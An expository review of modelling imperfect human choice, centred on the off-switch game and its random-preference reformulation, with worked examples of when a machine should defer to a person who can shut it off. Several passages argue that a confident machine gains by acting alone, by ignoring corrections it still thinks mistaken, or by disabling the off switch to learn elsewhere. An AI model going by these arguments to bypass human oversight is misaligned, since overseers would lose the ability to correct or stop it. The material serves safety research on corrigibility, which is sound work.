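# Modelling imperfect human choices as rational play under uncertain preferences

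## Inferring what people want when they choose imperfectly

Preference inference is the task of working out what someone wants from what they do. Economists have done this for decades. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and tries to infer their preferences. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the same task because a machine that helps people needs a goal, and people are very poor at writing their goals down, as Dragan (2017) argues in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*. Observing people's choices is another way to learn their goals.

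People sometimes choose badly because they slip, misread the situation, or stop thinking too early. A machine that takes every choice at face value will learn these mistakes as preferences, but it will learn very little if it dismisses too many choices as mistakes.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a person who chooses imperfectly as a perfectly rational player whose preferences are partly random. The person always does what best satisfies their current preferences, but those preferences are occasionally unusual by chance. The model therefore treats an error as a different preference, so ordinary game theory applies. Rival models hold the preferences fixed and put the error somewhere else. Nearly all of these rival models use the same few ideas.

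### Utility functions and human models

A utility function assigns a real number u(x) to each outcome x, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. Wängberg and colleagues define it so that u(x₁) ≥ u(x₂) exactly when the person prefers x₁ to x₂ (ties aside). Only the order of the numbers matters in this definition. If someone prefers tea to coffee, utilities of 2 for tea and 1 for coffee represent that preference as well as 200 and 1.

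Most models of imperfect choice need more than a ranking of the options, because they treat large differences in utility differently from small ones. The relative sizes of these differences can be inferred from preferences over gambles. Suppose a person ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, and has no preference between a certain coffee and a coin flip for tea or water. Then the utility of coffee is exactly halfway between the other two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences over gambles obey a few consistency axioms, some utility function represents them by its expected value. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but the function is otherwise unique, a result Pitis (2026) restates in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*.

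An observer can't see a person's utility function directly and has to infer it from their choices. This requires a human model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Suppose someone takes coffee over tea. If they always pick the option they like better, they prefer coffee. If they reliably pick the worse option, they prefer tea, and if they flip a coin, the choice carries no information about their preference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this assumption a "behavioural model" and finds that most of the literature uses one of three versions: the person chooses optimally, chooses by the noisy rule described below, or pursues a mixture of reward and unpredictability.

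The machine also has to know what the person was choosing from. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, read almost any human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which may be implicit. Somebody who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead, so the robot can conclude that stopping was probably better than whatever it was about to do. When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the ways they could have done it. No one ever writes such a list out, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine which guesses it wrongly may infer the wrong reward. (Someone who took the coffee because the tea had run out has not revealed much about tea.)

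### The noisily rational rule

The most common human model lets people make mistakes but makes costly mistakes rare. Suppose option a is worth d more to the person than option b. A noisily rational person chooses a with probability

$$P(\text{choose } a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-d/\beta)}$$

where β is the noise level. When the options are equally good, the probability is one half. When a is better by exactly β it is about 0.73, and when a is better by three times β it is about 0.95. As β shrinks towards 0 the person becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit the choice approaches a coin flip.

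*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a study of a machine that can act, shut down, or let a person decide, uses this form of the rule. Much of the literature, including Jeon and colleagues and Pitis, multiplies by β instead of dividing by it, so a large β means a very rational person. Those formulas match the one above if β is replaced with 1/β. Economists often use β for how much a person discounts the future.

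β comes in the same units as utility. Double every utility and double β as well, and no choice probability changes. A noise level of 1 therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the unit, a point that *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) handles by measuring all utility in multiples of a set number of tokens, the currency of its games.

With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(u/β), where u is its utility. This is called the softmax or Boltzmann-rational rule. Jeon and colleagues justify the rule as the most random pattern of choice open to a person who on average gets within a given distance of the best option. Pitis argues for it from the axioms that better options are always more likely to be chosen, and that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference in their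 value, not on what else is available. If ψ(d) is that ratio for a difference d, consistency among three or more options requires ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials.

With only two options, the argument doesn't single out the rule, since any increasing curve would satisfy the assumptions. Pitis also offers the axioms as advice for designing artificial agents, not as evidence about people. The second assumption is doubtful when options resemble each other. Suppose a traveller likes walking and the blue bus equally, and so rides half the time. If a red bus that differs only in its paint becomes available, the rule predicts that the traveller will ride two times in three. The noisily rational rule is convenient and widely used, but none of this shows that human errors follow it.

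### Learning a goal from one step

Given a model of how people choose, Bayes' rule converts their choices into beliefs about their goals. For example, a person is at a fork in a corridor, with the kitchen to the left and the study to the right, and a machine is meant to open the door to their destination before they arrive. The machine initially assigns each destination a probability of 1/2. Going left is worth 2 more than going right if the person wants the kitchen, and 2 less if they want the study. The person takes one step left.

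Say the machine assumes β = 1. A person who wants the kitchen steps left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88, and a person who wants the study does so with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule weighs each goal by how well it predicted the step:

$$P(\text{kitchen} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

If the machine instead assumes β = 4, the two probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38, and it gives the kitchen a probability of only 62 per cent. The person did the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes only from the assumption about the noise in their choices.

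The gap grows if the person faces the same choice repeatedly, because each step left multiplies the odds on the kitchen by exp(2/β), which is about 7.4 when β = 1 and about 1.65 when β = 4. The machine that assumes more noise needs four steps to become as confident as the other was after one. At β = 0, a single step makes the machine certain of the goal. But if the same person then turns right at the next identical fork, the two steps together have probability zero under either goal, and the calculation breaks down. The model therefore has to include some noise to handle a person who ever errs.

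Designers usually pick a value for β and keep it fixed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as standard when developers train language models on human comparisons of their answers. Whether a wrong guess is too high or too low seems to matter. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in small simulated grid worlds with demonstrators who ranged from random to optimal. With little data, the learning algorithm did better when it assumed a somewhat noisier demonstrator than the real one, and guessing slightly too noisy looked safer than guessing too rational. These results come from one algorithm in toy environments, but they fit the calculation at the fork, where too small a β produces more confidence than one step justifies.

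### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward function, which scores each thing that can happen at each step, and learns by trial and error how to collect a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000, according to the survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin, but this works badly with real demonstrations, which are noisy and sometimes poor. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir replaced the margin with the calculation from the corridor. They started with a prior over reward functions, treated each observed action as a softmax choice, and updated the prior. In place of an option's utility, this calculation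 uses the long-run value of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect to collect afterwards. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Many reward functions can produce identical behaviour, though, so a good fit does not guarantee the right reward function.

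### Games with hidden preferences

At the fork, the machine only watched. Once it also acts and the person responds, the two are playing a game in the technical sense. A game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

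To apply this, a player has to know the payoffs, but a machine that knew the person's payoffs would have nothing left to infer. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, explained why ignorance of payoffs had held back game theory. The first player's choice depends on what they believe about the second player's payoffs, on what they think the second player believes about the first player's payoffs, and so on without end.

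Harsanyi solved this by treating everything private about a player, both payoffs and beliefs, as the player's type. The game then opens with a lottery that draws a type for every player. Each player sees only their own type, but everyone knows the lottery's odds. This Harsanyi transformation turns a game whose rules are partly unknown into one with known rules and a hidden first move, much as in poker, where nobody sees the other hands but everyone knows the deck. A strategy is now a plan for what a player would do as each possible type. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of every player does the best it can against the others' strategies, given its beliefs about their types.

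MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information* has a small example. A firm is deciding whether to hire a worker, who knows their own ability. The firm knows only that three workers in four have high ability. If it does not hire, both sides get 0. Otherwise the payoffs are:

| Worker's type | Works | Shirks |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | firm 1, worker 2 | firm 0, worker 1 |
| Low ability | firm 1, worker 1 | firm −1, worker 2 |

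Once hired, a high-ability worker prefers to work and a low-ability worker prefers to shirk. The firm's expected payoff from hiring is therefore ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = ½, which is more than the 0 it gets from not hiring, so it hires. This is a Bayesian equilibrium. In a second Bayesian equilibrium, the firm does not hire and both types of worker plan to shirk. Hiring them would lose the firm ¼ on average, and the workers lose nothing by planning to shirk because they won't be hired.

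Harsanyi's method can be applied to a machine that does not know what its user wants by treating the machine as the firm, the person as the worker, and the person's utility function as their type. This relies on the strong assumptions that the machine starts with the correct probabilities over types and that the person responds optimally. Dragan also describes interaction between people and robots as a two-player game, but chooses not to model the person as solving it. The computation is intractable, and there are many equilibria when the person and the robot have different goals. Even without those problems, the model would poorly describe how people make everyday decisions.

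Still, the choices of rational players with private types can look completely random. In another exercise from the same MIT notes, a thief hides loot either inside a car or in its trunk, and a policeman has time to search only one of the two. In equilibrium, each picks either place with equal probability. A second version has a hundred thieves, half with a private liking for the trunk and half with a private dislike of it, and a hundred policemen who vary in the same way. Each person now does what they prefer, but an outsider who cannot see the private payoffs observes the same fifty-fifty pattern.

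### Where a mistake can sit

Suppose the person in the corridor wants to go to the study but still turns left. We could explain this mistake in at least four ways.

A person may know which option they prefer and still choose another by mistake. The noisily rational model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represents errors this way, with stable preferences and random choices.

The source of a person's mistake may lie in their utility function. On this view, a person who goes left when it serves them badly was, at that moment, trying to go left. Wängberg and colleagues propose a model of this kind, in which people's preferences vary and they always choose perfectly according to the preferences they have at the time.

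The person may also choose wrongly because they mistakenly believe the study is on the left. Better aim or steadier preferences would not correct this error. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies simulated people who share a goal but hold different beliefs about their surroundings, and recovers the same reward function from each person's choices. People can also be wrong about what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone who chooses noisily, based on an estimate of their own reward that becomes more accurate with experience.

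Finally, the imperfection may lie in the person's thinking. Perhaps the first few metres to the left are more pleasant and the person looked no further. Dragan describes people who take a mug from a robot with the most comfortable grip, even when they will have to change grip to put the mug on a shelf. People can have limited attention as well as limited foresight, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) allows for this by giving each feature of the options its own weight in each question. A weight of zero means the person answered as if the feature did not exist.

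The most useful help depends on where the error lies. A machine that treats a step as a slip can discount it and wait for another, but if a false belief seems likely, it might do better to point out where the study is. Two other views do not fit neatly into any of the four locations. One is that people behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them, so a choice may be partly a message to it. The other makes no assumption about where the error lies and uses large records of people's choices to fit a model of how they decide.

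## The person as a noisy chooser with fixed preferences

If every mistake is a random slip by a person with one fixed utility function, a machine should serve that utility function and treat the person's choices only as evidence about it.

A machine that can act as well as watch also has to decide when to trust the person's judgement over its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to study that decision.

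### The off-switch game

A machine has an action in mind that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act straight away, which covers any way of getting round the person's control, such as disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means that it announces the action and waits for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. Both players receive the same payoff:

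| Machine's move | Person would allow | Person would switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a machine is about to delete a folder of old files. It assigns a probability of ¾ to the person being glad of the space, in which case deleting is worth 4, and ¼ to the person still needing the files, in which case deleting is worth −8. Deleting without asking is therefore worth ¾ × 4 − ¼ × 8 = 1 on average. This is better than switching off, so a machine that could not ask would delete the files.

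To value the third option, the machine needs a human model. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The incentive to defer is then

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

The first term is the expected payoff from deferring, since the person gets U if they allow the action and 0 if they don't. The second is the expected payoff from the better of the two direct choices. The machine gains by deferring when Δ is positive and loses when Δ is negative.

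### A person who never errs

A rational person allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so π(U)U equals max(U, 0). This is never less than U or less than 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0, and Δ cannot be negative. If the machine thinks the action could be helpful or harmful, Δ is strictly positive. In the files example, deferring to a rational person is worth ¾ × 4 = 3, so Δ = 2.

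The proof does not depend on how confident the machine is. Even a machine that puts the chance of harm at one in a million gains a little by asking, at least when asking carries no penalty, as in this game.

Waiting can be worth more than the best direct choice only if the person's answer depends on U. If lightning were to hit the off switch with the same probability whatever the action was worth, π would be a constant p and waiting would be worth pE[U], which is never more than the best direct choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine would likewise see no benefit in waiting for a person if it treated them as part of the environment, with a fixed chance of pressing the button.

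### Deferring as a way of getting information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information cannot lower a rational decision-maker's expected utility. Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let g(k, j) be the probability of learning k multiplied by the expected utility of act j once k is known. Someone who decides now must pick the same act for every k, so their highest possible expected utility is maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j). Someone who learns k first can pick the best act for each k, which gives Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j). The second total can't be smaller, because someone who learns first can still pick the same act for every k. In the off-switch game, k is the person's answer, and the two acts are going ahead and shutting down.

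Skyrms notes, though, that the proof assumes the decision-maker will choose the best act after learning, and he imagines a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then picks the worst act. A machine that defers leaves the final choice to the person. The theorem's guarantee still holds if the person chooses well, but not if they might choose badly. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for decisions where the probabilities themselves are uncertain, showing that free information can have negative value for someone who must act on it, but not for someone who may ignore it.

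The comparison also shows how much depends on the person being the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine could learn about U another way, it might do best to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### What the person's mistakes cost

Now suppose the machine is certain that the action is worth u. The person's answer cannot teach it anything, so deferring can only lose. If u is positive, the best direct choice is to act, and the definition gives

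$$\Delta = \pi(u)\,u - u = -(1 - \pi(u))\,u$$

This is the chance that the person wrongly stops the action, times what is lost by stopping it. If u is negative, the best direct choice is to switch off, and Δ = π(u)u, which is the chance that the person wrongly allows the action, times the harm it does. Neither expression is ever positive, and each is zero only if the person makes no mistake, so a machine that is certain of u prefers to decide for itself if there is any chance of human error. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues appear to print the two cases the wrong way round, which would make Δ positive, but their conclusion is correct.)

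Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be nearly sure that it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler can't judge whether something has gone wrong, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reaches a similar result for a machine that receives orders and infers from them what the person wants. The best such machine obeys every order if and only if the person is rational.

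When an action is worth u, a noisily rational person errs with probability 1/(1 + exp(|u|/β)), so the average loss from mistakes is |u|/(1 + exp(|u|/β)). As the stakes |u| rise from zero, this average loss first grows and then shrinks, because the probability of an error eventually falls faster than the loss from each error rises. The average loss is never more than about 0.28β, however much is at stake.

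For an uncertain machine, Δ is what it would gain by deferring to a perfect person minus the average loss from the real person's mistakes. In the files example, the gain is 2. If β = 4, the average loss is 1.05, so the machine defers. If β = 20, the loss is 2.15, so the machine deletes the files without asking.

Suppose the person in the second case, with β = 20, had said no. That answer is such weak evidence that the machine would still expect the deletion to be worth about 0.3. A machine free to ignore the answer would go ahead and lose nothing by having asked, but one that had to obey would give up something it expected to be good. Whenever a machine would act if left alone, Δ equals the probability of a "no" times the loss the machine would expect from acting after hearing it. So the machine defers only if a "no" would change its mind, and it has no reason to accept a correction it would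 still think mistaken after taking the person's answer into account.

### The exact threshold for Gaussian beliefs

How uncertain does the machine have to be? The answer is simple if its beliefs about U follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that in this case

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the person overrules what the machine would have done alone. The second term is what the machine would lose if overruling happened at random, as with lightning. The first is larger when the machine is more uncertain and when the person's answer responds more strongly to U. Both terms depend on μ, σ and β in complicated ways, however, so the formula does not immediately show where Δ changes sign.

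Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary for a noisily rational person. The machine defers when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The proof is short. Take μ ≥ 0, so that acting is the best direct choice. Then

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - E[U] = -E\left[\frac{U}{1 + e^{U/\beta}}\right] = -E\left[\frac{U\, e^{-U/2\beta}}{e^{U/2\beta} + e^{-U/2\beta}}\right]$$

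where the last step multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−U/2β). Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(−U/2β) produces another Gaussian density, up to a positive constant K, with the same standard deviation and a mean of m = μ − σ²/(2β). If X follows this shifted distribution,

$$\Delta = -K\, E\left[\frac{X}{e^{X/2\beta} + e^{-X/2\beta}}\right]$$

The fraction takes opposite values at X and −X, so it averages to zero when the distribution is centred on zero. If m is positive, positive values of X carry more weight and Δ is negative, while a negative m makes Δ positive. The machine therefore defers when m ≤ 0, that is, when μ ≤ σ²/(2β). A negative μ gives the same result with acting and switching off exchanged, because π(−U) = 1 − π(U).

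Suppose β = 1 and the machine expects the action to be worth μ = 1. If σ = 1, the threshold is ½, so the machine acts without asking. If σ = 2, the threshold is 2 and it defers. Calculating each part of Δ shows why:

| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest μ at which the machine defers | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gain from deferring to a perfect person | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Average cost of the person's mistakes | 0.21 | 0.19 |
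| Δ | −0.13 | 0.21 |

The loss from the person's mistakes is about the same in both columns, but the machine has more to learn at σ = 2. The probability it assigns to the action being harmful rises from 16 per cent at σ = 1 to 31 per cent at σ = 2, and the possible harms include much worse ones.

Doubling σ quadruples the range of μ over which the machine defers, but too much uncertainty leaves the person worse off. If the correct σ is 1 and the designer sets it to 2, the machine in this example will defer when it should have acted, and the person will get 0.87 on average instead of 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a machine for customers with varying preferences, each of whom gives the machine a noisy estimate of U. The customers did best when the machine was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty did more damage when the machine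 had more actions to choose from, because it also had to work out which one to propose.

### Several machines at once

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) review the conditions for Good's theorem and note that it can also fail when other players are involved. Agrawal and colleagues found that deferring has the same weakness. In their example, two machines each control an advertising campaign, and one noisily rational manager (β = 1) can stop either machine. Each machine expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other to be worth −0.48, with σ = 1 in both cases. Since 0.48 is just below the threshold of ½, each machine would defer if the other were off.

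If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first campaign plus 0.6 times the value of the second. If both machines are waiting, the first machine's expected payoff is 0.41 if it launches and 0.39 if it keeps waiting, because waiting lets the manager run the other campaign alone. Once the first has launched, the second also does better to launch, with an expected payoff of 0.10 rather than 0.03. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both machines launch without asking, although each has a lower expected payoff than if both waited.

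If the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values, the machines defer as a group whenever each would defer alone. But Agrawal and colleagues call this result "knife-edge", because adding even a small constant to the joint value can break it. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) had earlier found special cases where suitable beliefs about the game and the person's rationality lead several machines to defer.

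### How well the noise describes people

The fixed-preference view is popular largely because it is easy to use. A single number, β, describes all the person's errors, and the results above follow from it in a few lines. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which infers preferences from people's comparisons, accepts that the noisily rational rule misses some details of human decisions but defends it for capturing the important fact that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. This is plausible, since people asked which of two sounds is louder make more mistakes as the sounds become more similar, and experiments with bets have found that the same happens as the bets become closer in expected utility.

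A choice can be hard because the options are difficult to compare, as well as because they are close in value. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports an experiment in which the researchers set the value of every option, so they knew exactly how far apart the options were. For the same difference in value, people chose less consistently when the options were harder to compare. A machine with a single β would treat a person's verdicts on a simple proposal and a complicated one as equally reliable if the same amount was at stake.

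The evidence on high stakes fits this model less well. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong, such as working out the chance of cancer after a positive test. Some could earn a standard laboratory bonus, and others could earn 100 times as much, which was more than a month's income. The larger bonus made the students take about 40 per cent longer, but in five of the six tasks it did not detectably change how often they erred. Error rates stayed between 40 and 90 per cent.

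The noisily rational rule, by contrast, predicts that errors fall sharply as the stakes rise. A person who picks the worse of two options 40 per cent of the time at ordinary stakes should almost never err if the difference in utility becomes 100 times larger and β stays the same. Even if 100 times the money increases the difference in utility only tenfold, the error rate should fall below 2 per cent.

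These students were solving puzzles, and most people probably find it easier to say whether they want a folder deleted. But the finding matters for the off-switch game, because the loss from mistakes is limited to 0.28β only if errors become rarer as the stakes rise. If a person would misunderstand the action however high the stakes, as the toddler would, the loss from their mistakes grows in proportion to the stakes. A large β correctly makes the toddler's answers unreliable, but it also implies that the toddler would judge well if the danger were great enough.

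### Whether the person is really a player

Wängberg and colleagues object to the model for a different reason. They call the original analysis "not fully game theoretic" because game theory assumes rational players, and a noisily rational person sometimes knowingly picks the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also consider the original analysis incomplete as game theory. Agrawal and colleagues keep the noisy rule but agree that the person in the single-machine version is not "an active player". The person has a type in Harsanyi's sense, namely U, but once π is fixed, only the machine has a decision to make, so a single formula for Δ is enough to determine its best choice.

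This does little harm in the game as it stands, because a rational person should allow the action exactly when U is positive, whatever the machine believes. The objection is stronger when the person has a reason to look ahead. If the machine will learn from today's answer and act alone tomorrow, a thoughtful person might refuse a slightly useful action to keep the machine from learning the wrong lesson. A fixed π(U) cannot represent this, because it makes the person's answer depend only on the value of today's action.

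Benavoli and colleagues respond by treating the person's choices as messages to the machine, while Wängberg and colleagues turn to random preferences.

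## The person as a rational player with random preferences

Wängberg and colleagues model the noisy chooser as a rational player who maximises a randomly chosen utility function, which is either the person's usual one or its exact opposite.

### Errors as opposite preferences

A person with utility function u who faces two options is p-rational if they choose the better one with probability p. At p = 1 they never err, and at p = ½ they do no better than a coin flip. At p = 0 they always choose the worse option, which makes them anti-rational.

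With two options, a p-rational person behaves exactly like a perfectly rational player who maximises u with probability p and −u with probability 1 − p. To prove this, take options x and y with u(x) > u(y). A rational player who maximises u chooses x, and one who maximises −u chooses y, because −u(x) < −u(y). The player with random preferences therefore chooses x with probability p and y with probability 1 − p, as a p-rational person does. The proof requires exactly two options, because someone who misses the best of three may pick the middle one, which is best under neither u nor −u.

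The proof does not depend on why the person errs. Wängberg and colleagues mention inconsistent preferences and lack of time as possible causes, such as having only milliseconds to judge a stock trade. They consider p-rationality a general model of irrationality because any cause of error results in some probability of choosing the worse option.

The value of p can also change from one decision to the next. A noisily rational person choosing between two options that differ in value by d is p-rational with p = 1/(1 + exp(−|d|/β)). The random-preference model can therefore reproduce the noisily rational model's predictions for any choice between two options, although it explains the errors differently.

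### Two lotteries and four games

Wängberg and colleagues then rebuild the off-switch game by applying the Harsanyi transformation twice, once for the value of the action and once for the person's type. Play runs as follows:

1. Chance draws U, the value of the machine's action to the person.
2. Chance draws the person's type, which is either rational (maximising u) or anti-rational (maximising −u).
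3. The machine, which has seen neither draw, acts, defers or switches itself off.
4. If the machine deferred, the person, who knows both draws, allows the action or stops it.

Harsanyi also pictures a lottery over types as chance picking the player from a mixed population. If p = 0.9, it is as if the machine had met someone picked at random from one in which nine people in ten want what is good for them and the rest want the opposite.

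The machine's job is to serve u whichever type it meets, so the action is always worth U to the machine. It is worth U to the rational type and −U to the anti-rational type. If the action does not happen, both players get 0. Once U and the type are drawn, multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number changes nobody's best move, so only the sign of U matters. This leaves four small games in which the action is worth 1 or −1 to each player.

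| Value of the action | Person's type | Payoffs if it happens (machine, person) | Person's answer | Machine's payoff from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U ≥ 0 | Rational | 1, 1 | Allow | 1 |
| U ≥ 0 | Anti-rational | 1, −1 | Stop | 0 |
| U < 0 | Rational | −1, −1 | Stop | 0 |
| U < 0 | Anti-rational | −1, 1 | Allow | −1 |

The two games with a rational person have no conflict, because both players get the same payoff in every outcome. The two games with an anti-rational person are zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. This is why Wängberg and colleagues treat the off-switch game as non-cooperative, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated it as cooperative.

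A machine that knew which of the four games it was playing would never need to defer. It could act when U is positive and switch off when U is negative, and deferring would never get it more than that. Deferring is useful only because the machine doesn't know which game it is playing. For example, suppose it knows that the person is rational but not whether the action is good. Deferring gets it 1 if the action is good and 0 if it is bad. Acting would get it 1 or −1, and switching off would get it 0 in both cases.

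The person has an easier problem than the machine because they move last and already know everything that affects their payoff, so they don't need to predict the machine or know the odds of either lottery. Each type has one best answer for each sign of U, and the Bayesian equilibrium consists of those answers plus the machine's best response to them. Modelling the person as a rational player makes the analysis fully game-theoretic, as Wängberg and colleagues wanted, but in this game the machine would make exactly the same calculation if the person were a noisy chooser who allowed good actions with probability p and bad ones with probability 1 − p.

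### The five statistics

To choose its own move, the machine has to weigh the four games against each other, so it needs the actual size of U again as well as the sign. Wängberg and colleagues use five statistics:

- P(U ≥ 0), the probability that the action is good or neutral
- e₊, the average value of U when U ≥ 0
- e₋, the average value of U when U < 0, which is a negative number
- p₊, the probability that the person is rational when U ≥ 0
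- p₋, the probability that the person is rational when U < 0

The last two can be very different. Somebody who approves everything has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, while somebody who refuses everything has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1.

If the machine defers and the person stops the action, the payoff is 0, so only the cases where the person allows it count. A rational person allows a good action, which happens with probability P(U ≥ 0)·p₊ and is worth e₊ on average. An anti-rational person allows a bad action, which happens with probability P(U < 0)·(1 − p₋) and is worth e₋ on average. The value of deferring is therefore

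$$V_{\text{defer}} = P(U \ge 0)\,p_+\,e_+ + P(U<0)\,(1-p_-)\,e_-$$

Acting without asking is worth P(U ≥ 0)·e₊ + P(U < 0)·e₋, which does not depend on the person at all. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$V_{\text{act}} - V_{\text{defer}} = P(U \ge 0)\,(1-p_+)\,e_+ - P(U<0)\,p_-\,|e_-|$$

The first term is the good that the machine expects to lose when the person wrongly stops a good action, and the second is the harm that it expects the person to avert by rightly stopping a bad one. Acting is better than deferring when the first term is larger.

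In Wängberg and colleagues' paper, Theorem 9 and Corollary 10 as printed don't match the proof. The theorem has p₋ where the proof has 1 − p₋, and under the printed corollary the machine would never prefer to act.

### A worked example

A machine has found a different flight for a traveller and can rebook it without asking. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the change would be good, in which case it is worth 10 on average. Otherwise the change is worth −20 on average. The traveller catches 70 per cent of bad changes, so p₋ = 0.7. Travellers differ in how readily they accept good ones:

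| | p₊ = 0.9 | p₊ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected good lost to wrongful stops | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Expected harm averted by rightful stops | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Value of acting | 4 | 4 |
| Value of deferring | 6 | 3.6 |

The machine should ask the traveller who accepts 90 per cent of good changes but not the one who accepts only 60 per cent. The two are equally good at spotting bad flights, but the second turns down so many good ones that asking loses more value than it saves. The machine's choice switches at p₊ = 0.65.

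The machine also learns much more from the first traveller's refusal than from the second's. By Bayes' rule, the expected value of the rebooking is about −9.1 if the first traveller refuses, but about +0.9 if the second does.

In this example, it helps more if the traveller gets better at accepting good changes than at catching bad ones. Raising p₊ by 0.1 adds 0.8 to the value of deferring, while raising p₋ by 0.1 adds only 0.4. A bad change does more harm than a good one does good, but good changes are four times as common.

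### When deferring is the best move

The machine also has to compare deferring with switching itself off, which is worth 0. Write G for P(U ≥ 0)·e₊, the expected good from acting, and H for P(U < 0)·|e₋|, the expected harm. Deferring is at least as good as either direct choice when

$$\frac{1-p_-}{p_+} \le \frac{G}{H} \le \frac{p_-}{1-p_+}$$

The machine should switch off below this range and act above it. The range runs from 0.33 to 7 for the traveller with p₊ = 0.9, but only from 0.5 to 1.75 for the one with p₊ = 0.6. G is 8 and H is 4 in both cases, so the ratio is 2.

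Wängberg and colleagues describe all five statistics as necessary, but the machine's choice depends only on p₊, p₋ and the ratio of G to H. If a rebooking were equally likely to be good or bad, worth 16 on average when good and −8 when bad, G and H would still be 8 and 4 and the machine would make the same choice.

The range is empty if p₊ + p₋ is less than 1, so deferring can be best only if the person is at least as likely to allow a good action as a bad one. Someone who gives the same answer whatever the action is worth has p₊ + p₋ equal to 1, and asking them never beats the best direct choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same for a person whose answer does not depend on U.

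If the person is equally reliable with good and bad actions, the machine should defer when that reliability, p, is at least the larger of G/(G + H) and H/(G + H). For the rebooking, the traveller must be right at least two times in three. With the folder of old files, where the machine had a ¾ chance of gaining 4 and a ¼ chance of losing 8, the person must be right at least 60 per cent of the time.

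### Errors that depend on the stakes

Wängberg and colleagues' formula works for any belief distribution but not for every pattern of error, although they say their result covers "arbitrary belief and irrationality distributions". They present it as more general than the original analysis, which used Gaussian beliefs and noisily rational choice.

The problem is multiplying p₊ by e₊. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated, so the formula requires the person's errors to be independent of the stakes, given the sign of U.

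For example, an action may be worth either 1 or 9 with equal probability, so it is certainly good. The person always allows it when it is worth 9 but wrongly stops it 40 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. They therefore allow it 80 per cent of the time, and its average value is 5, so the formula gives deferring a value of 0.8 × 5 = 4.0. The true value is ½ × 0.6 × 1 + ½ × 9 = 4.8. The formula's value is too low because it spreads the errors evenly over both cases, whereas the person makes them only when the action is worth 1 and stopping it loses little.

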